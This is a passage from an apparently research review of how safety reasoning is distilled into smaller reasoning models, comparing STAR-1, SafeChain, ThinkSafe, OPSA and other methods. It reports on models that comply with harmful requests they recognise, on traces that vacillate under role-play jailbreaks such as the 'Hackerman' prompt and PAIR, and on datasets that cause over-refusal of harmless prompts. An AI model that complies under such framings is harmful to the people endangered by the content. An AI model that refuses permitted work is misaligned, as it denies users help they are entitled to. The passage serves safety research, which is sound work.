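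If much of the benefit comes from the style of the reasoning, a teacher that isn't a reasoning model should be able to supply that style. Lippmann and Yang (2025), in *Style over Substance*, analysed 17,000 successful traces and found the same few stages, linked by phrases such as "Wait", "Let me check" and "What if". They prompted GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model, to imitate this pattern, and fine-tuned three chat models on about 18,000 of the results. The table shows accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition maths problems.

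| Training data | Llama, 3B | Ministral, 8B | Qwen, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4% | 52.8% | 76.8% |
| R1's traces | 68.4% | 78.2% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4o's traces in R1's style | 64.2% | 77.0% | 83.4% |
| The same style, ending in wrong answers | 48.2% | 62.8% | 80.2% |
| R1's answers without traces | 40.6% | 56.2% | 78.8% |

Training on GPT-4o's imitations helped the two smaller models nearly as much as training on the real traces, and traces with wrong answers helped more than right answers with no trace. *Shape of Thought* likewise reports that models improve when trained on traces that all reach a wrong answer. Lippmann and Yang caution that the wrong-answer traces still contain correct reasoning up to the answer, so they don't show that style alone is enough. GPT-4o also solves 75.4% of these problems without any special prompt, so its traces contained plenty of substance for the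 smaller models to learn.

### Tracing each sentence to the teacher or the student

A mimic might be expected to fall back on its old habits when it meets an unfamiliar problem. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, devised a way to check. They have the distilled student solve a new problem, feed its response back into the student, its teacher and the original model it started from, and record how probable each model finds each sentence. For a sentence of $n$ tokens with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, they use the geometric mean,

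$$p = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\log p_k\right),$$

so that a long sentence doesn't score low just for being long. Two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, for instance, give 0.6. Liu and colleagues then sort the sentences into four types:

- A shared sentence has nearly the same probability under all three models.
- A teacher sentence is clearly more probable under the teacher than under the original model.
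- A student sentence is clearly more probable under the original model than under the teacher.
- A boosted sentence is about equally probable under the teacher and the original model, but distillation has changed its probability, usually upwards.

If the teacher gives a sentence a probability of 0.6 and the original model gives it 0.2, it counts as a teacher sentence. If both give it 0.3 and the distilled student gives it 0.7, it counts as boosted, because the original model could already have written it and distillation made it more likely.

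Liu and colleagues applied this to the 7-billion-parameter R1-distilled model and two other distilled models, using problems from AIME 2024 and GPQA Diamond. The students produced teacher sentences on these new problems, particularly near the start, where they analyse the question and plan. In the 7- and 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek students, teacher sentences were more common in correct responses and boosted sentences in incorrect ones. Training new students on the responses with the most teacher sentences raised average accuracy by 1.7 to 2.5 points compared with training on randomly chosen responses. Counting sentences favours longer responses, so length may explain some of that gain.

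This is evidence against the strong form of the style view, which predicts that whatever the student copied should be useless on new problems. It doesn't rule out a weaker form, because the method measures how probable the wording is and so can't distinguish a teacher's ideas from its phrasing. A memorized opening would also appear at the start of a trace.

Other evidence for deeper learning has a similar gap. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) found more signs of trial and error in a distilled model than in one trained only with reinforcement learning, but much of its evidence comes from counting words. *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* (2025) found features inside the models for self-reflection and for checking calculations. Some reasoning features were unique to the distilled models, and adjusting them could make a model overthink or answer more directly.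 This is evidence of more than copied vocabulary, but a feature that controls how long a model deliberates doesn't necessarily make its deliberation sound.

### Where a refusal takes shape

A student model whose reasoning is empty can much more easily give a correct refusal by accident than a correct answer to a math problem. The study by Yamaguchi and colleagues examines most directly whether a distilled model's deliberation leads to its refusal.

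In one study, four reasoning models each wrote five traces for each of 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts, then five answers for each trace. Every answer was scored for compliance from 0 to 1. In all four models, scores varied less among answers that followed the same trace than among all the answers to a prompt, so the trace does affect compliance.

The researchers then selected the prompts where the trace almost entirely determined the score. The standard deviation of the scores was at least 0.43 across all answers to such a prompt, but averaged at most 0.03 among answers that followed a single trace. For all-or-nothing scores, a standard deviation of at least 0.43 means the model complied between about a quarter and three quarters of the time. For 32 of these prompts per model, the researchers cut the trace after each sentence and had the model write the rest ten times. If the ten answers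 differ, the trace up to that point has not yet determined the outcome.

In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the differences mostly disappeared early in the trace, often after the first sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning and deliberative alignment, they shrank gradually. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that a student that imitates traces, instead of discovering strategies through reward, may acquire "the form of deliberation without its full function". *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) places the decision even earlier, in the model's internal state at the first token of the trace.

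The suggestion is plausible, but a comparison of two models is weak evidence for it. The models differ in size, as the paper acknowledges, and also in safety training. GPT-OSS-20B had safety training, and there is no documentation that the Llama student did. A student trained on STAR-1 might deliberate more like GPT-OSS-20B.

A single stock phrase does not decide the outcome either. In the earlier example of two opening sentences, the one that led the Llama student to comply began with "I'm trying to figure out". Another opening for the same prompt, which was about identity theft, began with the same phrase but then repeated the request to "educate someone" about the crime. Its average compliance score was only 0.18.

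### Safe answers with the wrong reasons

*Beyond Safe Answers* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) instead tests whether the reasons in a trace are right. Its benchmark has 2,000 risky prompts, each with a human-checked account of the risks. GPT-4o grades whether the answer is safe and whether the trace correctly identifies all the risks. Some prompts contain a risk that is easy to miss, some combine several risks, and some mix a harmful request with a harmless one.

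R1 gave safe answers 94.6% of the time and explained the risk correctly 38.0% of the time, the highest of the 19 models tested. Its 70-billion-parameter student scored 86.7% and 23.5%, and its 7-billion-parameter student 66.6% and 8.7%. Most of the students' safe answers therefore came with a faulty explanation of the risk.

The study's design partly explains the size of the gap. Zheng and colleagues kept only prompts on which at least three of five reasoning models, including R1, had shown this kind of failure. Judging from the category scores, about 1,200 of the 2,000 prompts combine several risks, and a model needs to notice only one of them to have a good reason to refuse. R1 named them all in 20.8% of responses to those prompts, compared with 67.5% for the subtle risks. Some labels are also debatable. One prompt asks how to launder money for a drug business and how to ship restricted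 items legally. The paper cites a model's suspicion of the second request as an example of oversensitivity, but many people would share that suspicion.

Zheng and colleagues ran a test that is more useful for judging distillation, comparing six Qwen3 models before and after fine-tuning on STAR-1. The last three columns of the table show how often the trace identified the risks correctly.

| Model size | Safe answers | All prompts | Subtle risks | Harmful and harmless mixed |
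|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 41.1% → 80.5% | 5.9% → 17.3% | 7.1% → 41.7% | 25.1% → 29.6% |
| 1.7B | 79.9% → 92.8% | 15.4% → 24.4% | 31.7% → 55.1% | 34.0% → 46.1% |
| 4B | 95.6% → 97.6% | 25.6% → 31.5% | 51.9% → 65.9% | 53.1% → 49.7% |
| 8B | 97.1% → 97.7% | 28.6% → 32.5% | 54.8% → 67.0% | 56.4% → 51.2% |
| 14B | 98.2% → 98.0% | 31.8% → 35.2% | 61.6% → 71.6% | 57.6% → 50.8% |
| 32B | 96.5% → 97.9% | 34.0% → 36.5% | 63.3% → 69.7% | 57.0% → 49.8% |

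The smallest model's safety rose by 39 points but its correct accounts by only 11, roughly as expected if students copy only the form of the reasoning. All six models got better at spotting subtle risks, but the four larger ones got worse at recognising the harmless part of a mixed prompt. A student that had only learned to call more things risky would show the same pattern. The two smallest models improved on both, so they must have learned something about which things are risky.

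### How a copied habit could still help

A student may write "Let me check whether this breaks a rule" only because its teacher did, but the sentence still becomes part of the input for everything that follows, and the most likely continuation is a check. If the student can carry out the check, the copied sentence is useful. Lippmann and Yang's results fit this. Their 32-billion-parameter student went from 16.7% to 46.7% on AIME 2024 after training on GPT-4o's imitation traces, while GPT-4o itself scored 16.7% with the same style prompt. The researchers kept only traces with correct answers, but a student that copied only its teacher's phrasing would be unlikely to outscore it by so much.

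For safety, Zheng and colleagues found that models that described the risk more accurately also gave safer answers. *SafeRBench* (2025) found a correlation of about −0.95 between how well a model recognised the user's intent in its traces and how risky its answers were. Both studies compared different models, though, and a more capable model may do better on both measures without one causing the other.

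SafePath comes closer to testing the reply, because it trains a model to begin its trace with "Let's think about safety first" and leaves the rest of the reasoning alone. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, the 7-billion-parameter R1-distilled model trained this way refused every directly stated harmful request, as did the STAR-1 version. The SafePath version also refused 41.2% of harmless prompts, and both versions were less reliable when they had to piece together the harmful goal from fragments of a long text. *ThinkSafe* (2026) tested SafePath on Qwen3-1.7B and still found harmful responses to 46.6% of prompts across three benchmarks. A copied opening seems to be enough when the harm is stated directly, but much less dependable when the student has to infer the user's goal.

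## The case that the student can supply its own safety reasoning

Copying a teacher's deliberation is useful only if the student can do the checking itself, and on the latent-knowledge view it usually can. The reasoning models Yong and Bach studied, for instance, complied with requests they could recognize as harmful. Such models may not need a teacher to explain why a request is harmful. Their training to comply and to keep working on a problem keeps them from acting on what they already recognize, and a little safety training could change that.

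Learning from an outside teacher may even weaken the student's other abilities. A student that learns R1's phrasing and pacing along with its refusals changes the same weights it uses for mathematics and code, and it gains little safety if it could already recognize the harm. Training on refusals it wrote itself should make it about as safe without affecting those abilities.

### The safety tax

The safety tax is the loss of general reasoning ability caused by safety training. *Safety Tax* (2025) introduced the term in a study of models trained first for reasoning and then for safety. Safety training restored the safety that reasoning training had damaged, but training on SafeChain lowered accuracy on all three reasoning benchmarks. Training on DirectRefusal, a dataset that pairs harmful requests with a short fixed trace and a refusal, restored more safety but lowered accuracy more.

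The paper conjectures that safety training reduces a model's capabilities less when the data is close to the model's own output. SafeChain's traces came from the 70-billion-parameter R1-distilled model, so they should be close to what the 32-billion-parameter one would write. But that student's safety also improved less than the other students' did, so the trade-off between safety and capability remained.

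*SAVeR$^2$* (2026) gives a formal definition. If $\mathcal{J}_r$ is a model's reasoning performance, $\theta_0$ its parameters before safety training and $\theta$ its parameters afterwards, the change is

$$\Delta_r = \mathcal{J}_r(\theta) - \mathcal{J}_r(\theta_0),$$

and a negative value is a tax of that size. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term more broadly, for any loss of general performance, and calls the loss inevitable.

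The loss of reasoning accuracy from safety training varies widely between studies. Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on STAR-1, and its average reasoning accuracy fell by 17.1 points. Wang and colleagues had measured an average loss of only 1.1 points with the same dataset, but their students were R1-distilled models, so R1's safety traces were similar to the students' own reasoning. The difference fits the latent-knowledge view, though the two studies also used different benchmarks and training settings.

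### How ThinkSafe gets refusals from the student

*ThinkSafe* removes the outside teacher. It starts from SafeChain's prompts, which are already labelled harmful or harmless, and a copy of the student with its weights frozen.

1. An instruction goes in front of each harmful prompt: "The following prompt is harmful. You should refuse to answer the prompt."
2. The frozen student writes a trace and an answer. It answers the harmless prompts without any added instruction.
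3. Llama Guard checks all the responses, and the researchers discard those it labels unsafe.
4. The student trains on the remaining traces and answers, paired with the original prompts. The instruction is gone.

Deliberative alignment also removes text from the prompt before training, but that text is OpenAI's policy on how to judge a request. This instruction already contains the verdict, and the model has to supply the reasons.

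Even small models can usually supply their own safety reasoning. The filter removed 4.8% of Qwen3-0.6B's responses to harmful prompts, under 1% of those from the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions, and 12.9% of those from the smallest R1-distilled model.

This doesn't show that the student recognized the harm, because the instruction already identified which prompts were harmful. A student could learn to separate the two sets of prompts from these labels, much as it would from ordinary labelled examples. The instruction also doesn't seem to work mainly by eliciting careful analysis of the request. When the researchers asked Qwen3-0.6B to evaluate the risks or examine the user's intent before refusing, the resulting students were less safe than with the plain order to refuse.

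### The closest safe target

The theoretical argument for self-written refusals uses KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions $r$ and $p$ over possible responses $y$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p) = \sum_y r(y)\log\frac{r(y)}{p(y)}.$$

The frozen student's distribution over responses to one prompt is $p$. The training data, which may include only responses the guard model accepts, comes from a distribution $r$. The divergence of $r$ from $p$ is zero when the two are identical, and large when $r$ favours responses that are very unlikely under $p$.

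Write $\alpha$ for the probability that the student produces an acceptable response without help. Write $p^+$ for the student's own distribution after removing the unacceptable responses and scaling up the rest so that they sum to 1. The lemma in *ThinkSafe* states that

$$\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p) = -\log\alpha + \mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p^+).$$

The first term is the same for every safe target. The second is never negative and is zero only if $r = p^+$. So the student's own filtered distribution is the closest safe target, and any other is farther away by the value of the second term.

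Suppose a harmful prompt has three possible responses, and the guard accepts both refusals:

| | Frozen student | Its own filtered distribution | Filtered, with the instruction | Outside teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief refusal | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Refusal explaining the danger | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Compliance | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| KL from the frozen student | 0 | 0.916 | 0.923 | 1.582 |

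The student refuses acceptably with probability 0.4, and $-\log 0.4 = 0.916$ using natural logarithms. No safe target can be closer than that. The teacher's preference for long refusals adds

$$0.2\log\frac{0.2}{0.75} + 0.8\log\frac{0.8}{0.25} = 0.666.$$

The instruction to refuse adds only 0.007, because it makes both kinds of refusal more likely without much changing the balance between them.

ThinkSafe uses the instruction because a student that usually complies rarely produces refusals to train on. ThinkSafe also tested training without the instruction, using SafeChain's rule that all five responses to a prompt must be safe. If each response had a 40% chance of being safe, that rule would keep about 1% of prompts. Training Qwen3-8B this way did not make it safer. The test mostly shows that the all-five rule suits this purpose badly, since one safe response per prompt would have been enough.

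The comparison with a teacher then comes down to one inequality. Let $\lambda$ be the share of harmful prompts, $G_b$ and $G_h$ the teacher's average excess on harmless and harmful prompts, and $H$ the average excess that the refusal instruction causes. ThinkSafe's training data is closer to the student than the teacher's exactly when

$$(1-\lambda)G_b + \lambda G_h > \lambda H.$$

ThinkSafe has no excess on harmless prompts, where it uses no instruction. It can still do worse than distillation from a teacher if the instruction pushes the student into refusals it would almost never write otherwise and the teacher writes much as the student does. Model size doesn't appear in the inequality, so a teacher of the same size can write just as differently from the student as a larger one.

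A lower KL does not mean better judgment. Suppose the brief refusal in the table misreads the request and the longer one correctly identifies the danger. The lemma still selects the distribution with more brief refusals, because the student already gives them higher probability. A teacher that improved the student's judgment would have to move it away from its present distribution, which would raise the KL. The paper acknowledges that its measure describes how well the training data preserves the student's distribution and doesn't determine how the trained model performs.

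### ThinkSafe against outside teachers

*ThinkSafe* compares the methods on Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The table covers the 0.6- and 8-billion-parameter models. "Harmful" is the average rate of harmful responses on HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak. "XSTest" is the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the model refuses. "Reasoning" is average accuracy on four mathematics and science benchmarks.

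| Training | Harmful, 0.6B | XSTest, 0.6B | Reasoning, 0.6B | Harmful, 8B | XSTest, 8B | Reasoning, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6% | 5.2% | 45.0% | 26.0% | 0.4% | 76.1% |
| DirectRefusal | 30.7% | 83.6% | 40.6% | 18.1% | 37.6% | 78.0% |
| SafeChain | 60.4% | 0.0% | 39.9% | 38.9% | 1.2% | 78.7% |
| STAR-1 | 48.4% | 22.4% | 41.7% | 18.3% | 6.8% | 78.6% |
| ThinkSafe | 37.4% | 6.4% | 44.0% | 5.6% | 1.2% | 78.4% |

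At 8 billion parameters, ThinkSafe cut harmful responses by more than three quarters with almost no extra refusals on XSTest. A lower threshold for refusing can't explain that combination, although ThinkSafe did worse on harder harmless prompts. At 0.6 billion parameters, DirectRefusal produced fewer harmful responses, but only by refusing nearly everything.

The reasoning scores support the latent-knowledge view less well. The smallest model lost one point with ThinkSafe and three to five with the other datasets, as that view predicts. But the 8-billion-parameter model improved with every dataset, and the two datasets from outside teachers did no worse than the model's own traces. So neither safety training nor learning from another model's reasoning necessarily lowers reasoning scores.

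The comparison may also be unfair to STAR-1. The researchers trained every student with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a model and leaves its original weights fixed. After STAR-1 training with LoRA, the 7-billion-parameter R1-distilled model still gave harmful responses to 47.9% of StrongREJECT prompts. Wang and colleagues had reported a 99.0% safety rate for the same student, dataset and benchmark. Because LoRA is a light form of training, it probably favours text the student already predicts well, and ThinkSafe's traces are much more predictable than STAR-1's. For Qwen3-1.7B, ThinkSafe's traces had a perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token) of 1.55, compared with 7.35 for STAR-1's.

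STAR-1 still led to fewer harmful responses than ThinkSafe on the 8-billion-parameter R1-distilled model (14.1% versus 24.9%). But it also led to more refusals of harmless XSTest prompts (12.0% versus 1.6%) and left reasoning accuracy about three points lower.

### Exchanging traces between model families

*ThinkSafe* separates the effect of another model's traces from the effect of a bigger teacher by swapping data between models of similar size. Qwen3-1.7B and the 1.5-billion-parameter R1-distilled model each wrote a dataset under the refusal instruction and then trained on the other's. Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning average fell by 22.6 points, to about 42%. That is below the 53.8% average of the model that wrote its training data, so having a weaker teacher doesn't fully explain the drop. A swap between Qwen3-8B and the 7-billion-parameter R1-distilled model also reduced reasoning accuracy in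 both directions. These results are the best evidence in *ThinkSafe* that unfamiliar traces themselves harm reasoning.

The safety results from the same exchange fit poorly with the latent-knowledge view, because both students improved more with Qwen's traces than with their own. The smaller R1-distilled model's safety average, which combines the three harmful-response rates with XSTest refusals, improved by 14.3 points with Qwen's traces and 8.0 with its own. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the gains were 25.3 and 14.3 points. However, training on Qwen's traces also weakened both models' reasoning.

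### Putting a teacher's reasoning in the student's words

If foreign wording is the problem, a student could keep the teacher's reasoning and change the wording. Xie and colleagues call this distribution-grounded refinement. They ask the student to rewrite the reasoning in each teacher trace in its own words, and then the answer. If the student writes more than 5,000 tokens or comments on the task instead of doing it, they use the original text.

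The study tested this on s1.1-7B with DirectRefusal, STAR-1, and R1-ACT. Traces in R1-ACT follow a fixed sequence of understanding the request, assessing its harm, and deciding how to respond. Before safety training, the model averaged 57.8% on reasoning and 38.3% on safety.

| Dataset | Reasoning, original text | Reasoning, rewritten | Safety, original text | Safety, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
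| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |

Rewriting recovered most of the loss from DirectRefusal and more than half of the loss from R1-ACT, but only 3.4 of the 17.1 points lost with STAR-1. STAR-1 is the best test of whether another model's reasoning causes the loss, because it is the dataset with full, varied reasoning from a stronger model. The two larger recoveries may have more to do with breaking up a rigid template than with matching the student's style, since training on a thousand copies of one short trace could easily teach a model to stop reasoning.

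Xie and colleagues also report that accuracy falls as the trained model drifts further from the original. They measured drift by comparing the two models' responses to MATH500 problems. A model that has lost mathematical ability will write different solutions, so some of this correlation comes from measuring the same loss twice.

Their few-example experiment tests latent knowledge more directly. Training on just 10 STAR-1 examples raised the average safety rate to 98.2%. Ten examples can't teach a model what is dangerous about weapons, fraud and identity theft, so it must have known a good deal already. But the same model answered only 30.2% of the harmless XSTest prompts, down from 100%. The examples mostly activated refusal, and the result provides little evidence about how well the model could tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

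### Correcting the student as it writes

ThinkSafe's traces are the student's own, but the student wrote them under an instruction it won't see later, and it then copies them from start to finish. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, argue that this copying is a second source of the tax. Their method, OPSA, lets the student respond to the bare prompt. A frozen copy reads the same response with an extra instruction $c$ in its context, and at each token the training reduces

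$$\mathrm{KL}\left(p_{\bar\theta}(\cdot \mid c, q, y_{<t})\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid q, y_{<t})\right),$$

where $q$ is the prompt, $y_{<t}$ is what the student has written so far, $p_{\bar\theta}$ is the frozen copy and $p_\theta$ the student. (The main experiments average this with the same divergence taken in the other direction.) Where the two already agree, almost nothing changes. In Qwen3-0.6B the disagreement was largest in the first ten tokens and on words like "Sure" and "Here", so the correction falls mainly on the start of the response.

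The instruction for harmful prompts tells the model to refuse briefly and not to give even a safer version of the answer. The instruction for harmless prompts tells the model that the request is safe and that it must not refuse. Fu and colleagues choose the harmful-prompt instruction by its teacher flip rate, the share of harmful prompts on which adding it changes the frozen model's response from unsafe to safe. In three models, instructions with higher flip rates produced safer students. The paper reports no corresponding rise in over-refusal, but its appendix shows that Qwen3-0.6B's refusals on harmless WildJailbreak prompts rose from 0.3% with the weakest instruction to 23.5% with the strongest.

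The main comparison trained all the weights of five Qwen3 and R1-distilled models on SafeChain's prompts. Averaged over the five, reasoning accuracy fell by 4.5 points with SafeChain's outside traces, 3.5 with ThinkSafe's self-written ones and 0.4 with OPSA. Replacing the outside teacher therefore reduced the loss by one point, and no longer training the student to copy traces reduced it by about three more. OPSA also beat ThinkSafe by 4.0 points on a combined score for safety and over-refusal, but it is slow to train. In a similar comparison on Qwen3-0.6B, *ThinkSafe* reports that on-policy self-distillation took 37.2 hours of training, while ThinkSafe took about three hours, including data generation, and was nearly as safe.

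Giving the frozen copy written principles instead of an order to refuse can make the student safer but less helpful. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation*, tested this on Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that reads images as well as text. Its safety score on one benchmark rose from 68.6% to 99.5%, but judges found its answers more helpful than the original model's only 25% of the time, where 50% would be a tie. The answers had become short and formulaic because having the principles in context made the teacher's own answers terse and cautious, and training exaggerated this. The student wasn't copying the principles themselves, since its answers shared few words with them.

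Wen and colleagues therefore retrain the teacher first, with the principles in the prompt. It learns from the original model's own answers to ordinary requests and, for safety-related requests, from stronger models' answers that the original model has rewritten. The retrained teacher then corrects the student token by token. The resulting student won 77.8% of comparisons with the original model on safety and 81.3% on helpfulness, and lost only about two points on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning with images. When the researchers left the self-generated examples out of the teacher's training, safety held up but the MathVista score fell by another eight points.

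### Can a self-taught student exceed what it recognizes?

A student can't correctly explain a risk it fails to detect. If it is told to refuse a request whose risk is subtle, it may invent a reason, and a guard model that checks only whether the response is safe will still accept it. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, the 7-billion-parameter R1-distilled model rarely explained the risks correctly, so training it on its own traces would presumably teach it to refuse with the same poor explanations.

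The researchers partly concede this. *ThinkSafe* assumes that the student has kept safety knowledge from earlier training, and suggests that models without any may first need an outside teacher or reinforcement learning. It says the R1-distilled models had such training, though this is undocumented. The smallest of them gained the least from ThinkSafe. Fu and colleagues likewise expect a model to benefit less when later training has overwritten more of its safety knowledge.

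One could reply that these students aren't purely self-taught. Labels mark which prompts are harmful, and the guard model filters out some of the students' mistakes, so they could learn distinctions they didn't previously draw. This outside help makes the ceiling less strict, but it also means the student doesn't supply everything itself.

Wen and colleagues reply more directly, reporting that their student clearly outperformed its own teacher on both safety and helpfulness. But they tested the teacher without the principles that were in its prompt while it was teaching, so the student may have beaten only a weakened version of it. The teacher's safety examples also began as answers from stronger models.

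## Which parts of a reasoning trace make the student safer

If safety traces teach judgment, the arguments in a trace should affect how safe the student becomes. On the latent-knowledge view, nearly any trace that ends in a refusal should work. Zhang, Loye and colleagues at Tsinghua University and Huawei tested this fairly directly in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025). They fine-tuned four reasoning models on six versions of a safety dataset that differ mainly in their traces.

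### Six datasets and four students

They put 200 harmful questions from HarmBench into 20 hand-written jailbreak templates, which made 4,000 prompts, and collected responses in six ways:

- Default: R1 responds with no special instruction.
- RealSafe: R1 responds under the RealSafe-R1 prompt, which asks it to watch for illegal or unethical risks.
- Improved: R1 responds under a stricter prompt.
- Short: GPT-4o writes a brief trace that considers whether the request is harmful.
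- Template: GPT-4o goes through eight fixed categories of harm and marks each one yes or no.
- None: the trace is empty, and the answer is always the same one-sentence refusal.

The researchers used ReasoningShield, a guard model that checks the trace as well as the answer, to select safe responses. They sampled 1,000 of these for each dataset and added 100 harmless XSTest prompts with R1's answers to limit over-refusal. The students were three R1-distilled models (Qwen at 7 and 32 billion parameters, Llama at 8 billion) and Qwen3-14B.

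The four middle columns of the table show each student's ASR, averaged over three ways of asking 50 harmful questions: directly, as a persuasive appeal, and with the PAIR attack. The last column shows the average share of 150 other harmless XSTest prompts that the students refused. Lengths are in tokens and include both the trace and the answer.

| Training data | Length | Qwen 7B | Llama 8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen 32B | Harmless refused |
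|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | 63.3% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 52.0% | 2.0% |
| Default | 566 | 38.0% | 36.0% | 58.0% | 31.3% | 1.9% |
| RealSafe | 435 | 14.7% | 10.7% | 13.3% | 7.3% | 5.5% |
| Improved | 397 | 6.7% | 6.0% | 6.7% | 3.3% | 7.5% |
| Short | 155 | 7.3% | 6.0% | 12.7% | 1.3% | 6.9% |
| Template | 176 | 4.0% | 7.3% | 2.7% | 2.7% | 9.4% |
| None | 17 | 63.3% | 34.7% | 1.3% | 26.7% | 4.8% |

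With only 50 questions, one changed answer moves the ASR under a single attack by two points, so the smaller gaps in the table don't mean much.

### Why R1's safe answers taught so little

Every response in the default dataset had passed the safety check, yet all four students still complied with more than 30% of the attacks, and Qwen3-14B barely changed. Zhang, Loye and colleagues examined R1's traces and found five patterns that they thought could do damage:

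- Lack of safety awareness: the trace treats a harmful request as a neutral task.
- Strong vacillation: the trace recognizes the harm but weighs giving the harmful content anyway.
- Weak vacillation: the trace rejects the harmful core of the request but considers going along with its harmless framing, such as a character, a story or an output format.
- Harmful additions: the trace includes details that would help someone do the harm, perhaps while explaining why it is dangerous.
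- Inconsistency: the answer contradicts the conclusion of the trace.

In one example of weak vacillation, the user asks how to hire a hitman without getting caught, and wants two replies, one from GPT and one from an unhinged character called Hackerman. Early in its trace, R1 rules out giving instructions, then works out how both replies can stay in character without them. A safety classifier is unlikely to flag this reasoning as unsafe.

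The researchers had OpenAI's o3 label the responses before and after filtering. Most of the patterns became rarer, but the share of responses with weak vacillation doubled from 33% to 66%. Filtering only removes responses, so of every 100 original responses, at most 33 with weak vacillation could remain. For these to make up 66% of the filtered data, the filter must have discarded at least half of the responses, most of them without weak vacillation.

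When the 7-billion-parameter student was trained on sets of 250 examples, removing every risky pattern except weak vacillation didn't lower its attack success rate. Removing weak vacillation as well cut the rate from 45% to 21%.

The prompts may have changed along with the traces. Only 6.6% of R1's responses were free of all five patterns, and these probably came from the simpler jailbreaks, which didn't ask the model to play a character. The answers also changed, because when R1 plans in its trace to stay in character, it usually answers in character. So the experiment shows that these examples harm the student, but not how much of the harm comes from the trace.

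The result still poses a problem for the judgment view, because separating the harmful part of a request from the harmless part, and helping with the harmless part, is more or less what good judgment would look like here. Perhaps R1 can play Hackerman without revealing anything harmful, while the much smaller student learns to play the character but can't avoid revealing harmful information. This explanation is close to the style view, in which the student copies a habit without the skill that made it safe. But it also means that the content of a trace matters, since the damaging traces came from the same model and had the same format as the others.

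### Telling the teacher to stop deliberating

Filtering out all the risky patterns would have discarded most of the data, so the researchers changed the prompt. The RealSafe prompt addresses the lack of safety awareness, and the improved prompt also targets vacillation and inconsistency. It instructs R1 to begin the answer with "Sorry" and to refuse at once, "without considering any alternative ways to fulfill the request", even if the request is fictional or hypothetical.

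PAIR was the strongest of the three attacks. Averaged over the four students, its success rate was 76% before safety training, 63% after training on the default traces, 26% with the RealSafe prompt and 13% with the improved one. With the improved prompt, average reasoning accuracy was about two points lower than before safety training, though the Llama student lost 5.3 points.

The improved prompt mostly asks for less weighing of options and a more uniform answer, so the study doesn't show that better reasoning makes students safer. It also doesn't separate the effect of a firmer trace from the effect of an answer that always opens the same way.

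The improved prompt didn't entirely stop R1 from vacillating. In the paper's example of an improved trace, the user asks for instructions for making a poison and tells R1 to open its reply with an evil laugh. R1 refuses to give the instructions but plans to start with the laugh, which is weak vacillation by the paper's definition.

The improved traces also compare well with STAR-1's, which cite policies and passed a much stricter filter. The 7-billion-parameter STAR-1 student had an ASR of 42% under PAIR and refused 34% of the harmless prompts, compared with 12% and 6.7% for the student trained on improved traces. The reasoning may not be the cause, because Zhang, Loye and colleagues' harmful training prompts were all jailbreaks and their harmless ones came from the same benchmark as the over-refusal test.

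### Short traces and checklists

The short and template traces worked about as well as the improved ones, at less than half the length. The average ASR under PAIR was 13.5% with short traces, 7% with template traces and 13% with improved traces. The choice of teacher may partly explain this, because GPT-4o wrote the short and template traces. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the short traces instead, the 7-billion-parameter student's average ASR doubled from 7.3% to 14.7%. The improved traces also gave 14.7% when Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced R1. The choice of teacher therefore made more difference than the length of the traces.

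Zhang, Loye and colleagues compared three traces for the poison request and found that in each one the model identifies what the user is asking for, checks it against rules, and refuses. The long trace adds other possibilities, such as that the user might only be curious, but these rarely change the verdict. This fits the evidence in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* that models mostly use traces to rationalize decisions they have already made. The researchers also suggest that extra deliberation may give an attacker more to exploit.

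Most of this is compatible with the judgment view, since the important step may be matching the facts of a request to a rule, which a short trace can do. The checklists are harder to defend as judgment. The checklist for the poison request marks "harassment" and "misinformation" as yes, on the grounds that instructions for making a poison could be threatening and that false information about the poison could be dangerous. If a student can learn to refuse from reasons like these, it probably isn't relying on their quality.

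DirectRefusal goes further and uses the same short trace for every request. *Safety Tax* trained s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, on 1,000 DirectRefusal examples and, separately, on 1,000 harmful requests from SafeChain with long traces. The share of harmful answers fell from 60.4% to 0.8% with the fixed trace and to 30.8% with the long ones. Average reasoning accuracy also fell, from 63.4% to 32.5% with the fixed trace and to 56.3% with the long ones.

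Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B separately on DirectRefusal, whose traces are a stock sentence, and on STAR-1, whose traces cite a policy and apply it to the request. The student ended up about equally safe either way, and it answered similar shares of the harmless XSTest prompts (49.8% after DirectRefusal and 49.2% after STAR-1). But STAR-1 preserved much more of its reasoning ability. Neither dataset contained harmless prompts, so the student never saw the policies lead to a different verdict. That may be why it didn't learn to tell harmless prompts from harmful ones.

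### Taking the trace away

If a stock sentence is enough to make a student safer, an empty trace might be too. In the Tsinghua and Huawei study, the effect of empty traces depended on the student. The 7-billion-parameter model was no safer than before training. ASR roughly halved for the 8- and 32-billion-parameter models and fell to 1.3% for Qwen3-14B, tied for the lowest in the table.

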